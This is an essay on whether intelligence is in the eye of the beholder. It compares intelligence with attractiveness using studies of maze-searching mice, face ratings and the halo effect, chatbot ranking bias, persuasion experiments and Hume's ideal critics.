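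Most studies also measure job performance by judgement, using supervisors' ratings. Researchers correct for random disagreement between supervisors, but this doesn't remove biases they share. If all supervisors are impressed by quick talkers, and quick talkers do well on tests, the correlation between test scores and ratings will partly reflect how impressive people seem. Spearman had the same worry about the village, where his judges might have shared prejudices.

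In 1932 and again in 1947, Scottish schools gave an intelligence test to almost every 11-year-old in the country. Researchers later compared the scores with death records and found that children with higher scores tended to live longer. Whether someone has died is not a matter of opinion, so teachers or employers could not have produced this result by giving generous marks.

However, the Scottish findings don't show that intelligence itself keeps people alive. Children from richer families may have scored higher and also had better food and housing. Illness in early childhood could both lower a child's score and shorten her life. High scorers may also have stayed at school longer, found safer jobs or smoked less, although these could be ways in which intelligence affects survival. Adults' opinions could also have affected survival indirectly, if adults gave better opportunities to children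 who seemed bright. The findings are good evidence that the tests measured something real about the children or their circumstances, but they don't settle whether it should be called "intelligence".

### Resembling a clever person

In 1979, the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who led the 1996 review, argued that nothing deserves the name "intelligence" in the way that testers suppose. He relied on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on how people categorize things. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis took up Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the things a word refers to need not share any one feature. A kitchen chair, an armchair and a beanbag are all chairs because each is similar enough to a typical chair, or prototype.

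Neisser thought that we apply the term "intelligent person" as we apply "chair", by comparison with a prototype. People who share a culture imagine a typical intelligent person, who perhaps reasons well, speaks fluently and learns from mistakes, and they call others intelligent if they resemble her closely enough. Two intelligent people might resemble her in quite different ways. Neisser held that intelligence is not an inner quality, just as being a chair is not, so there is nothing to measure beyond how closely somebody resembles the prototype.

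Sternberg and colleagues (1981) studied what the prototype contains by asking laypeople and experts on intelligence which kinds of behaviour they associated with an intelligent person. The two groups largely agreed, but laypeople gave more importance to social competence. Linn (1989) points out that intelligence is both a scientific and a folk concept, which often causes confusion.

People in other places include more social qualities in their idea of intelligence. *Is non-conformity weird?* reports that *nzelu*, the closest word to intelligence in the Chi-Chewa language of rural Zambia, refers to social responsibility as well as intellectual ability. Among the Kokwet in Kenya, helpfulness and obedience are important parts of intelligence, or *ngom*.

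*The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001) compared a community's concept of intelligence with test results. The Luo people in a Kenyan village used four main words for intelligence: *rieko*, *luoro*, *paro* and *winjo*. Other children, teachers and adults in the community rated children on these qualities. The ratings fell into two groups, cognitive competence and social and emotional competence. Only *rieko* and the cognitive group correlated with scores on Western ability tests and with school results in English and mathematics. The tests arguably miss the social and emotional part of what these villagers mean by intelligence.

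### Which abilities, and how much of them

This is strong evidence that culture affects which qualities people call intelligence. It is weaker evidence for Neisser's conclusion, because a person resembles a prototype by having its features. If the prototypical intelligent person reasons well, Anna's resemblance in this respect depends on how well she reasons. Her neighbours may overestimate her reasoning, and testing her on problems with known answers can show that they have. The Luo study also found that people's ratings partly agreed with Western test scores, which would be surprising if each culture had entirely invented its own idea of cleverness.

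Neisser could correctly reply that the test covers only one feature and that somebody has to decide how much each feature counts. The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys (1994) defined intelligence as all the intellectual skills and knowledge a person has acquired, and he relied on agreement among experts to determine which skills are intellectual. The experts' opinion therefore determines which skills count, but not how many of them a particular person has. Similarly, *g* depends on which tests a psychologist includes, and Legg and Hutter's totals depend on how they weight the environments.

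Flynn builds this division into his definition. In his exchange with Haier and Sternberg, he proposes first finding out which mental problems people in a particular time and place most want solved, and then seeing who learns to solve them better or faster if everyone has an equal opportunity. He says Aboriginal Australians ranked map reading far above the logical analysis that schools teach, because they needed it to avoid dying of thirst.

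Flynn's research gives an example of what happens when priorities change. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns, the Dutch average rose from 80 in 1952 to 100 in 1982. Flynn doesn't believe the average Dutch person in 1952 was close to being mentally disabled. He thinks that over those 30 years, the country came to attach more importance to the kind of logic the test requires.

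Researchers can also test abilities that schools ignore. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a test of what 85 children in a village in western Kenya knew about herbal medicines, which the villagers consider important for coping with their environment. The villagers' needs made this knowledge worth testing, but whether a child knows which plant to use for an illness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how clever the child is.

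For some social qualities, observers may affect how much of the quality a person has, as well as whether people count it as part of intelligence. *Luoro*, for example, is close to the English word "respect", and how respectful a child is may depend partly on whether her elders feel respected.

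## How accurate are people's impressions of intelligence?

Spearman's village judges ranked children they had known for years, and he could not tell whether the judges were responding to the children's remarks, manners or age. Later researchers have tried to isolate what people respond to by showing them strangers, photographs and cartoon mice.

### Clever mice and lucky mice

In *Outcome or Strategy* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), people watched animations of a mouse looking for a treat in a maze and rated the mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. The mouse knew the layout of the maze but not where the treat was. The treat was equally likely to be in any square the mouse had not yet seen, and these squares were shown in dark.

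A sensible mouse goes first to the place where it will see the most new squares for the fewest steps. Imagine a maze with four dark squares, three in a room on the left and one in a room on the right, with each room two steps away. A mouse that tries the left room first has a 75% chance of finding the treat after two steps. Otherwise it has to come back and try the other room, which takes six steps in all. On average it needs

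0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 steps.

A mouse that tries the right-hand room first needs five steps on average, so its plan is worse. But if the treat is on the right, this mouse finds it in two steps, while the mouse with the better plan takes six.

Kryven and colleagues could therefore separate the quality of a plan from its outcome. They programmed some mice to plan as well as possible and others to start with a hunch about where the treat was, which happened to be right. Some mice forgot where they had already been, and some occasionally chose a worse direction. For these slips, the program gave each direction a value, which was higher if it would reveal many squares soon, and then chose by the rule

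probability of a direction = e^(value ÷ τ) ÷ sum of e^(value ÷ τ) over all directions,

where τ sets how careless the mouse is. Kryven (2018), in *Attributed Intelligence*, works through a maze in which going east has a value of 0.148 and going south has a value of 0.093. With τ at 0.01, a mouse there would go east more than 99% of the time. With τ at 0.1, it would do so only about 63% of the time.

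In the first experiment, 12 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated the mice that planned best at an average of 4.7 when they were lucky and 4.6 when they were unlucky. Mice that found the treat through a lucky hunch averaged 3.9. The reason for a mistake also mattered. Mice that made occasional slips averaged 4.1, and those that were also forgetful averaged 3.0. Kryven suspects that viewers rated forgetful mice low because the explored squares stayed visible on the screen, so viewers assumed the mice could see them too.

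The second experiment used 30 people recruited online. Half of the animations stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the treat, so viewers had only its plan to judge. The viewers fell into two groups:

| Mouse | Average from 19 people who judged plans | Average from 11 people who judged outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, lucky | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Best plan, unlucky | 4.5 | 3.3 |
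| Lucky hunch | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Good choice, animation stopped early | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor choice, animation stopped early | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Very forgetful and inefficient | 1.1 | 1.3 |

People in the smaller group rated a mouse with a lucky hunch 1.6 points higher than a mouse that planned perfectly but was unlucky. When they didn't see the outcome, they rated good and poor choices about the same.

Kryven measures efficiency by how well a way of planning would do on average, so one short search is weak evidence of efficiency. Legg and Hutter used the same reasoning when they attributed a player's survival to "dumb luck". By this standard, the people who judged plans were more accurate. Their ratings correlated at 0.65 with the planners' true order of efficiency, compared with 0.40 for the people who judged outcomes.

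However, the second group may have had a reason for their ratings. Kryven and colleagues suggest that some of them credited lucky mice with a hidden skill, such as a good sense of smell. A mouse that could smell the treat would do best to walk straight to it. If so, these viewers' ratings reflected a mistake about what the mouse could perceive rather than a difference in taste.

### Better planners make better judges

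Kryven then tested whether people's own ability affects what they respond to. She had 94 people search 12 mazes and then rate recordings of other people's searches. On average, 86% of a person's steps matched those of an ideal planner. She also calculated how much higher each person rated efficient searches than inefficient ones. This difference had a correlation of 0.54 with the person's percentage of ideal steps, so people who planned better also tended to distinguish more sharply between efficient and inefficient searches.

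In this experiment, even people who said they judged by outcomes gave high ratings to efficient searchers who were unlucky, though they still tended to overrate inefficient searchers who were lucky (one participant admitted that "we all like lucky winners!"). Practice may have taught these people to recognise a good plan, but Kryven had no comparison group that rated the searches without practising first.

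Another of her experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants who solved none or one of the problems rated lucky searches about a point higher than equally efficient unlucky ones. Those with better scores showed no reliable preference for luck. In *Plans or Outcomes*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues again found that the importance people gave to plans and outcomes was related to their cognitive reflection. They conclude that people judge plans when they have enough information and mental capacity, and otherwise rely on the outcome.

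So how intelligent a mouse seems does depend on who is watching. But unlike tastes, the ratings can be more or less accurate. Weaker planners' ratings tended to be further from the mouse's efficiency, which a computer can calculate without using anyone's ratings.

People also have preferences about how someone thinks, even when the results are the same. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports on studies by the psychologist Wim De Neys and colleagues, in which people read about a slow, deliberate thinker and a quick, intuitive one. They rated the deliberate thinker as more intelligent even after learning that both were right 95% of the time. This is surprising, because the intuitive thinker gets equally good results in less time. The raters may have assumed that a deliberate thinker would cope better with unfamiliar problems, which is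 a prediction about performance that researchers could test. But if people kept the preference after learning that both thinkers did equally well on every kind of problem, they would be responding to a style of thinking rather than an ability.

### Judging intelligence from a face

*Looking smart and looking good* (Zebrowitz, Hall and colleagues, 2002) compared strangers' judgements of intelligence from photographs with the IQ scores of the people pictured. The judgements were more accurate than chance for children and people at puberty, marginally so for people in middle adulthood, and no better than chance for adolescents and older adults. Zebrowitz and colleagues think the judges may have been relying on attractiveness, which was a valid cue to IQ at the ages when the judgements were accurate. If faces showed intelligence directly, it would be hard to explain why they stopped doing so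 in adolescence.

Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr (2014), in *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, photographed 40 male and 40 female biology students at Charles University in Prague. The students did not smile and avoided cosmetics and jewellery. They took an intelligence test that lasted nearly two and a half hours. Of the 160 raters, 85 judged the photographs for intelligence and 75 for attractiveness.

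Male and female raters agreed closely about who looked intelligent, with a correlation of 0.88. Much of this agreement reflected how attractive the people in the photographs looked. Ratings of intelligence and attractiveness had a correlation of 0.76 overall, 0.50 for photographs of men and 0.90 for photographs of women. Yet attractiveness had no significant relationship with IQ in either sex.

Psychologists call this the halo effect, the tendency of one good impression, such as good looks, to raise ratings of unrelated traits. It can hide whatever accuracy the ratings have. Suppose that ratings of intelligence have a correlation of 0.2 with IQ and 0.76 with attractiveness, and that attractiveness is unrelated to IQ. If we hold attractiveness constant, the correlation between the ratings and IQ rises to

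0.2 ÷ √(1 − 0.76²) ≈ 0.31.

After making an adjustment of this kind, Kleisner and colleagues found that men with higher IQs looked more intelligent to the raters. The link was clearest for figural intelligence, the ability to work with shapes and spatial patterns, and absent for verbal intelligence. For women, they found no link between IQ and perceived intelligence even after the adjustment.

Kleisner and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that people can "accurately gauge" a man's intelligence from a photograph. Their main result uses the average of many people's ratings, which cancels out much of the error in each one. When they analyzed each rater separately, the average correlation with men's IQ was only 0.061, even after adjusting for attractiveness. A correlation that small means IQ accounts for less than 0.4% of the variance in one person's ratings. Someone who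 meets a stranger has only her own impression and can't statistically adjust it for his looks. The finding also rests on 40 men from one faculty.

The raters shared an idea of what an intelligent face looks like. Faces that seemed intelligent tended to be long, with widely spaced eyes, a large nose, a slightly upturned mouth and a pointed chin. But Kleisner and colleagues found no relationship between face shape and IQ. If the raters did pick up on the men's intelligence, they probably didn't do so from these features.

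*Blinded by Beauty* (Talamas, Mavor and Perrett, 2016) compared ratings of students' faces with their grades instead of their IQ. The study used photographs of 67 female and 33 male students at the University of St Andrews and averaged each student's grades across all the courses they had taken. Raters expected attractive students to do better, but attractiveness did not predict actual grades. Ratings of how conscientious the students looked predicted their grades better than ratings of how intelligent they looked. As in the Prague study, the ratings became more accurate after an adjustment for attractiveness.

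Grades are an imperfect check on impressions of intelligence, because they also reflect how hard students work. Talamas and colleagues add that people mean different things by "intelligence", which makes it difficult for raters to agree with one another or with any single measure.

### The same person with a better face

In these studies, the attractive and unattractive faces belonged to different people, who might also have differed in other ways. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, avoided this problem by comparing two pictures of the same person. They started with photographs of 462 people and applied a beauty filter to a copy of each, using software that smooths the skin and reshapes features such as the eyes, nose and chin. Each of the 2,748 raters judged ten pictures, without seeing both versions of the same person or being told about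 the filter.

The filter raised attractiveness ratings by a median of one point on a seven-point scale and lowered nobody's. The same people also received higher ratings for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. A filter can't make anyone more intelligent, so the change in the ratings must have come from the picture. Beauty may not have been the only cause, since the filter also removes wrinkles and may make people look younger or healthier.

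Gulati and colleagues found that the halo effect was weaker among the filtered pictures, where differences in attractiveness explained about 90% less of the variation in perceived intelligence than among the originals. They suggest that filters could reduce the bias. But a filter that makes everybody attractive may just leave smaller differences for people to notice, and someone who uses one still gains an advantage over someone who doesn't.

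### Are attractive people more intelligent?

If attractive people were more intelligent, the halo effect would often lead observers to the right answer. The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa reported that they are, using data in which teachers had rated children's looks. But teachers know how their pupils do in class. A teacher who thinks a girl is clever may find her better looking as a result, so a reverse halo effect could produce the correlation. Kleisner and colleagues mention that Kanazawa's methods and conclusions have attracted strong criticism.

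Mitchem and colleagues later studied a large group of twins whose facial attractiveness and intelligence had been measured independently of each other. According to Talamas and colleagues, this was the largest sample to date, and it showed no relationship between attractiveness and intelligence. Mitchem and colleagues also pointed out problems in the earlier research, including small samples and publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null ones.

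The two results may be partly compatible, because children may differ from adults. Kleisner and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found a modest correlation between looks and intellectual competence in children but none in adults. Zebrowitz and colleagues found evidence that several processes connect looks with intelligence as people grow up. Genes, nutrition or medical care could affect both a child's face and brain. Intelligent people might take better care of their health and appearance. Adults might also expect more of attractive children and give them more opportunities to learn.

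The last possibility would give observers a real influence on intelligence. Talamas and colleagues describe two reviews that both found that teachers expect attractive pupils to do better. If a teacher spends more time on a child because she is pretty, she may become better at reading. But the teacher's opinion would only be a cause of her ability, as a good school might be, and she would still be able to read if he changed his mind about her.

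A later study by Zebrowitz and Gillian Rhodes suggests why people go on trusting looks. Attractiveness predicted intelligence only among the less attractive half of the faces, but raters relied on it for all of them. They judged beautiful people to be more intelligent than fairly good-looking ones, even though that difference in looks did not predict intelligence.

### Listening to people

People judge intelligence better when they can hear someone speak. Kleisner and colleagues list some correlations from earlier research between strangers' ratings and measured intelligence: 0.28 for faces, 0.38 for films with sound, and as high as 0.53 for fluent speech. For silent films, there was no significant correlation. These figures come from different studies, so the exact order may not be reliable, but the comparison between silent films and films with sound suggests that hearing the voice or the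 words helped raters. Surprisingly, close acquaintances' ratings correlated with measured intelligence at only 0.31, and self-ratings at only 0.29.

A likely explanation is that speaking uses some of the abilities that intelligence tests measure. Speakers have to find the right words and put their thoughts in order, and a listener can notice how well they do it. Similarly, the mouse's route through the maze is an example of the planning that the viewer is trying to judge. A face is at best an indirect sign of intelligence. Still, listeners will often be wrong about individuals, because a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the differences between people.

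### Judging AI systems by their answers

Fluency is a less reliable guide to the abilities of language models, which can write smoothly about subjects they get seriously wrong. Yet people's impressions of their answers help determine how the models rank. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site calculates ratings from these votes, much as chess organisations calculate Elo ratings from games.

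Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, lists and bold type. To correct for this, the people who run the site can include style in the formula for the odds that model A beats model B:

log-odds of A winning = A's strength − B's strength + effect of the difference in style.

Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A's longer answers add 0.3 to its log-odds of winning. A will then win about 57% of the votes. The calculation estimates the effect of style from all the votes and removes it, so the two models get the same adjusted rating.

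Kleisner and colleagues adjusted for attractiveness in a similar way. But a face has no effect on a person's score in a written test, whereas a longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information. Adjusting for length can therefore remove some real merit along with the bias. It also doesn't correct for features that the formula leaves out, such as flattery. And a user may vote for the friendlier of two answers without thinking that it came from the more intelligent model.

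In 2025, the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared how accurate language models' answers were with how accurate people thought they were. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. This is better evidence of a mistake than the votes are, because the questions had correct answers.

According to PsyPost, language models in De Neys's studies rated deliberate thinkers as more intelligent than intuitive ones, in almost exactly the same pattern as the human raters.

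### What do these errors prove?

The gap between impressions and scores shows that perceived and measured intelligence are different, since the beauty filter changed people's impressions without affecting the scores. This doesn't show that intelligence is independent of observers, because someone who thinks it consists in people's impressions can deny that the test measures it. We can call the impressions wrong only if we assume that the scores are closer to the truth, which that person disputes.

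In the crudest version of her view, this answer commits her to saying, implausibly, that the filter made people more intelligent, at least for those who saw the filtered pictures. She also has to say that a mouse with a bad plan was more intelligent, for some viewers, because somebody had hidden the treat in a convenient place.

A more careful defender can say that only suitable observers in suitable conditions count. She may compare judging intelligence from a photograph to judging the colour of a tomato in a dark cupboard. The evidence partly supports her, because impressions become more accurate when people can hear someone speak, and people who plan well are better judges of plans.

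However, she then has to say which observers and conditions are suitable. If she chooses ordinary people in ordinary conditions, as in the formula for colour, the halo effect becomes part of the definition. The raters in Prague agreed very closely with one another, and they judged good-looking people to be more intelligent. Their agreement would make good looks part of intelligence, even though their ratings hardly predicted how well anyone could reason.

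She could exclude judgements influenced by looks, but she would need a reason. The obvious one is that looks don't affect how well a person solves problems, which is a fact about the person's ability rather than anyone's response. Or she could rely only on expert planners who have watched a mouse search many mazes. Their ratings would probably match its efficiency very closely, because they would be comparing its choices with the best ones available. But then the mouse's efficiency explains their verdict, and she still has to show why the mouse needs that verdict to be intelligent.

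She can also reply that people would never have counted efficient searching as intelligent if it hadn't impressed them. That may explain how they chose the standard, but it doesn't change which mouse needs fewer steps on average.

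## Is intelligence like attractiveness?

Desmond and Haslam think that intelligence and beauty are the same kind of property, even though counting a mouse's steps can show that a viewer overrated its plan, but nobody has a similar way to prove someone wrong about a beautiful face. They argue that people evolved to notice both. People ignore most of their surroundings but notice a sudden noise, the smell of a bakery, an attractive passer-by or a clever solution to a problem. An ancestor who noticed clever neighbours could copy, befriend or marry them.

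Judgements of both also differ from person to person. Parents, pet owners and AI researchers find intelligence in different places, and Desmond and Haslam see no need for them to agree. Neither "intelligence" nor "attractiveness" seems to name a single thing. One face may be beautiful because of the eyes and another because of the smile, and one person may be clever at chess and another at diplomacy. Having a word for something doesn't guarantee that it exists. Desmond and Haslam give the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was present in everything that burns.

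But all of this is also true of physical strength. People can judge a stranger's strength at a glance, probably because it once mattered in fights. Their judgements differ, and "strength" covers gripping, lifting and throwing, which don't always go together. Yet whether a woman can lift 80 kilograms doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of her. So intelligence could share all these features with beauty without depending on observers.

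The evolutionary argument even suggests that intelligence does not depend on observers. If noticing intelligence helped our ancestors, there must have been something useful to notice. In Desmond and Haslam's story, people benefited from noticing how their neighbours survived leopards because the neighbours' methods worked. A sharpened stick helps to keep a leopard away whether or not anyone admires the person who sharpened it.

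### How far people agree about faces

If beauty were only in the eye of the beholder, different people's ratings of the same faces would hardly correlate. Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000), in *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?*, tested this by combining the results of many earlier studies. They calculated how well one group's average ratings would predict another group's, and also how well one person's ratings predict another person's:

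| Ratings | Correlation between groups' averages | Correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Of adults, within one culture and ethnic group | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Of children, within one culture and ethnic group | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Of adults, by different ethnic groups in one culture | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Of adults, by people in different countries | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Langlois and colleagues preferred the figures for groups because they wanted to know how much raters in general would agree. They concluded that beauty "is not simply in the eye of the beholder", and added that even young infants prefer the same faces as adults. The figures for different countries are surprisingly high, but they come from only nine studies, whose results varied widely.

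Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, objects that the figures for groups don't show that individuals have similar tastes. Averaging many ratings cancels out the differences between raters, so a large enough group will produce a reliable average even if its members hardly agree. For *n* judges whose ratings have an average correlation of *r* with one another,

reliability of the average = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

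With 80 judges and a correlation of 0.1, this is 8 ÷ 8.9, or about 0.90. That is as high as the figure in the first row of the table, although any two of these judges would agree very little.

The lower correlations between pairs of raters don't prove that taste is mostly private either, because people are not perfectly consistent. Suppose two judges' ratings correlate at 0.4, and each judge's ratings also correlate at only 0.4 with her own ratings a week later. The judges would then agree with each other as much as with themselves, so all of their lasting taste would be shared.

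### Shared and private taste

Hönekopp therefore had every judge rate every face twice, a week apart. Suppose that Peter, Paul and Mary receive average ratings of 3, 4 and 5. If Anne gives them 3, 4 and 7 both times, she has a private preference for Mary. If she gives Mary 7 one week and 5 the next, at least part of the difference is noise. Hönekopp estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from shared preferences and how much from stable private ones, and then calculated

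private share = private taste ÷ (private taste + shared taste).

In his first experiment, this was 0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 0.72), or about 49%. Jessica is a harder case. She gives Peter, Paul and Mary 1, 2 and 3, so she ranks them in the usual order but marks them all lower. She may just use the scale differently, or she may really find them less attractive. Hönekopp did the calculation both ways, which gives two figures for each experiment:

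| Faces | Judges | Correlation between two judges | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white people | 31 white people | 0.39–0.40 | 49% or 57% |
| 60 Asian, Black and white people | 31 Asian, Black and white people | 0.31–0.34 | 56% or 65% |
| 54 white people | 100 German students | 0.42–0.43 | 44% or 57% |

In the third experiment, judges who gave higher marks also tended to look at the faces longer. This suggests that people like Jessica do find the faces less attractive, at least somewhat, so the lower figures probably underestimate private taste.

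Private and shared taste were about equally important in all three experiments, but the result depends heavily on which faces the judges see. When Hönekopp used only the middle-rated half of the faces, the private share rose to 84%. When he used only the most and least attractive quarters, it fell to 35%. Most people can tell a film star from a plain face, but they may disagree about whether Leonardo DiCaprio is more attractive than George Clooney.

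### Where private taste comes from

Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015), in *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, looked for the source of these differences. They first tested the preferences of more than 35,000 volunteers on a website, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). Medical News Today reports that two people chosen at random agreed only 48% on average, even after adjusting for how inconsistent people were with themselves. This is close to Hönekopp's result.

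Germine and colleagues then compared twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while other twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes explained differences in taste, identical twins would agree much more than other twins. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, give Germine's estimate of the genetic contribution to individual preferences for faces as 22%, and a later study's estimate as 30%. When they reanalysed Germine's data, identical twins agreed about faces only slightly more than other twins did, and the difference could have been due to chance. The difference was clearer in the later study's data.

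Most of the variation therefore comes from people's experiences. These are mainly experiences that children in the same family don't share, so two sisters who grow up together may still have quite different tastes. Evolution might explain why nearly everyone prefers certain faces, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the differences between people's tastes.

To decide whether attractiveness depends on observers, we need to know whether anything besides the judges' responses could show that they are right or wrong. How much the judges agree does not settle this. Nearly everyone agrees that sugar tastes sweet, but sweetness may still consist in how sugar tastes to people. Party guests may disagree about the weight of a cake, but their guesses do not determine what it weighs.

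Researchers treat attractiveness and intelligence differently. Hönekopp told the people judging attractiveness that there were no right or wrong answers. Langlois and colleagues note that, for a long time, researchers defined people as attractive when raters agreed that they were. For intelligence, they separated other people's ratings from test scores. The same distinction allowed Feingold (1992), in *Good-Looking People Are Not What We Think*, to find that good-looking people seem more intelligent although their looks have only a trivial connection with measured mental ability. To make a similar discovery about attractiveness, he would have needed a measure of it that didn't depend on people's responses.

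Researchers may have treated the two differently out of habit, so asking the same questions about a face and about an engineer is a better test of whether the difference is real.

### Could everyone be wrong?

Suppose nobody finds Clara's face beautiful. It might still be beautiful if she lived alone on an island where any visitor would admire her, or if everyone she met were prejudiced against people with red hair. But suppose instead that millions of people from every culture have looked at her without hurry or prejudice, and that nobody has felt the least attraction or ever would. Then it is hard to see how her face could still be beautiful.

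Imagine that an engineer, Ines, designs 20 footbridges over gorges that differ in width, rock and wind. Her boss signs the drawings, the villagers praise him, and her colleagues think she is slow. All the bridges stand. If an ordinary design had a 70% chance of standing in such places, all 20 would stand by luck about once in 1,250 times. Ines thinks she was lucky. But if she would also do better than other engineers at the next gorge, she and everyone else are wrong about her ability.

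Someone who thinks intelligence depends on suitable observers could say that well-informed engineers would recognise Ines's ability if they saw her calculations, just as visitors to the island would recognise Clara's beauty. On this view, only unsuitable observers can be wrong about either property. The two cases still differ if Ines's method is too complicated for anyone to follow, because even the best engineers would then have to judge her ability by how her bridges had performed.

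### Would it have its effects if nobody noticed?

Attractiveness has large effects on how people are judged and treated. Langlois and colleagues estimate that about 75% of attractive children receive better-than-average judgements from others, compared with 25% of unattractive children. For adults, the figures are 62% and 38%. Even people who already know them judge attractive people more favourably, and attractive people also receive better treatment.

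All these effects depend on somebody's response. The response need not be conscious, since a voter may prefer a candidate's face without realising it. But Rachel's looks would not have made Jacob work if he had not responded to them.

Langlois and colleagues describe a theory that attractive faces signal good health, which has effects whether or not anyone notices it. But a healthy woman resists an infection because of her immune system, and she would resist it equally well if nobody found her face attractive.

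Some effects of Ines's intelligence also depend on other people's opinions. She won't get a promotion if her boss thinks she is slow. But her bridges carry people across the gorge even if nobody has heard of her, and they stand because she chose the right materials and shapes.

This question can't settle the matter alone, because a property may need an observer to have any effect without consisting in the observer's response. The date on a buried coin, for example, may have no effect until someone digs it up and reads it, but the date doesn't depend on the reader. Ines's case is more informative because it shows that intelligence can have effects when nobody is responding to it. Intelligence therefore can't consist in anyone's actual response, though it might still consist in how suitable observers *would* respond.

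### Wright's question

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright adapted this question to people's judgements in the best conditions. Suppose suitable observers judge someone intelligent exactly when she is. We can still ask whether they judge her intelligent because she is, or she is intelligent because they judge her so.

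Large eyes make a face beautiful only because people like them. Hönekopp mentions that faces with large eyes tend to receive higher ratings, which may make it seem that people find these faces beautiful because they *are* beautiful. The size of the eyes explains why people respond as they do, but if people had always preferred small eyes, the same face would have been less beautiful.

Suppose Ines braces a bridge with triangles, which keep their shape under load better than rectangles do. Other engineers think this was intelligent because it stops the bridge from twisting in the wind. If they all came to prefer the look of rectangles, the triangles would still stop the twisting. The engineers judge the choice intelligent because it works, and whether it works doesn't depend on what they think of it.

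If people stopped admiring the ability to keep a bridge up, villagers who needed to cross a gorge would have as much reason as before to hire Ines. By contrast, a casting agency that chose actors with large eyes only to please audiences would drop this rule as soon as audiences stopped liking large eyes. This difference is a reason to doubt that keeping a bridge up counts as intelligence only because people admire it.

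People who hire a bridge builder would have their own purpose for the bridges. A retreating army might want a bridge that collapses behind it, and a builder whose bridges stay up would fail by that standard. But the army could find this out by watching her bridges, without asking anyone how clever she is.

### Attractiveness as a measurable power

Someone could reply that attractiveness is an ability too, the ability to attract people. We can measure it if we specify which people and in what conditions, as when Yudkowsky fixes the admirer in his formula for sexiness. For example, we could define a face's attractiveness as the average rating that German students would give it. With the 100 students in Hönekopp's third experiment, the averages had a reliability of 0.99. Such a measure needs high agreement between groups, even if individual students often disagree.

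On this definition, people can be wrong about attractiveness. A casting director may misjudge what the students will like. The students may all be wrong too, if each likes a face but assumes that the others don't. A face that nobody has seen can be attractive, just as a glass that nobody has dropped can be fragile. The reply is therefore right that attractiveness can be a matter of fact, and that a property can depend on observers even if people can be wrong about it.

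But this fact is about how people respond. If the students' tastes changed, the same face would have a different value. On this definition, a face produces the students' liking for it. Ines's ability is also a power to produce certain results, but those results are bridges that bear loads.

### Persuading people

Some intelligent acts work by changing how people respond. A negotiator, teacher or fundraiser can't succeed without affecting somebody's mind, so their abilities may seem more like beauty than like engineering skill.

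Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this kind of ability. In their first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than this neutral chat did:

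| Persuader | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

In their last study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured real donations to the charity Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective at raising money as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

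These results depend entirely on people's responses, but those responses are changed opinions and donations, not judgements of the persuader's intelligence. People's responses are part of the task, as they are in selling cars.

The results also depended on the conditions. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People may disagree about whether speed should count as part of intelligence, just as they may disagree about which harness to use in a test, but their disagreement would not change the effect in either condition.

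Beauty can also help people persuade others. An attractive canvasser might collect more money than a plain colleague who says the same things. On Legg and Hutter's definition, her success would not make her more intelligent, because her face, like her bank balance, is part of the environment. But if she learns when a smile will help and smiles then, that choice does count towards her intelligence.

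### Hume's critics

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume suggested a position between treating beauty as personal taste and treating it as completely independent of observers. In an essay on taste, he proposed that the standard of beauty is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, fine perception and practice, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. In his view, most people can be wrong about a poem, even though its beauty still depends on how people respond to it. Someone could likewise let a panel of ideal judges decide who is intelligent.

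Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a large barrel. Both say the wine is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

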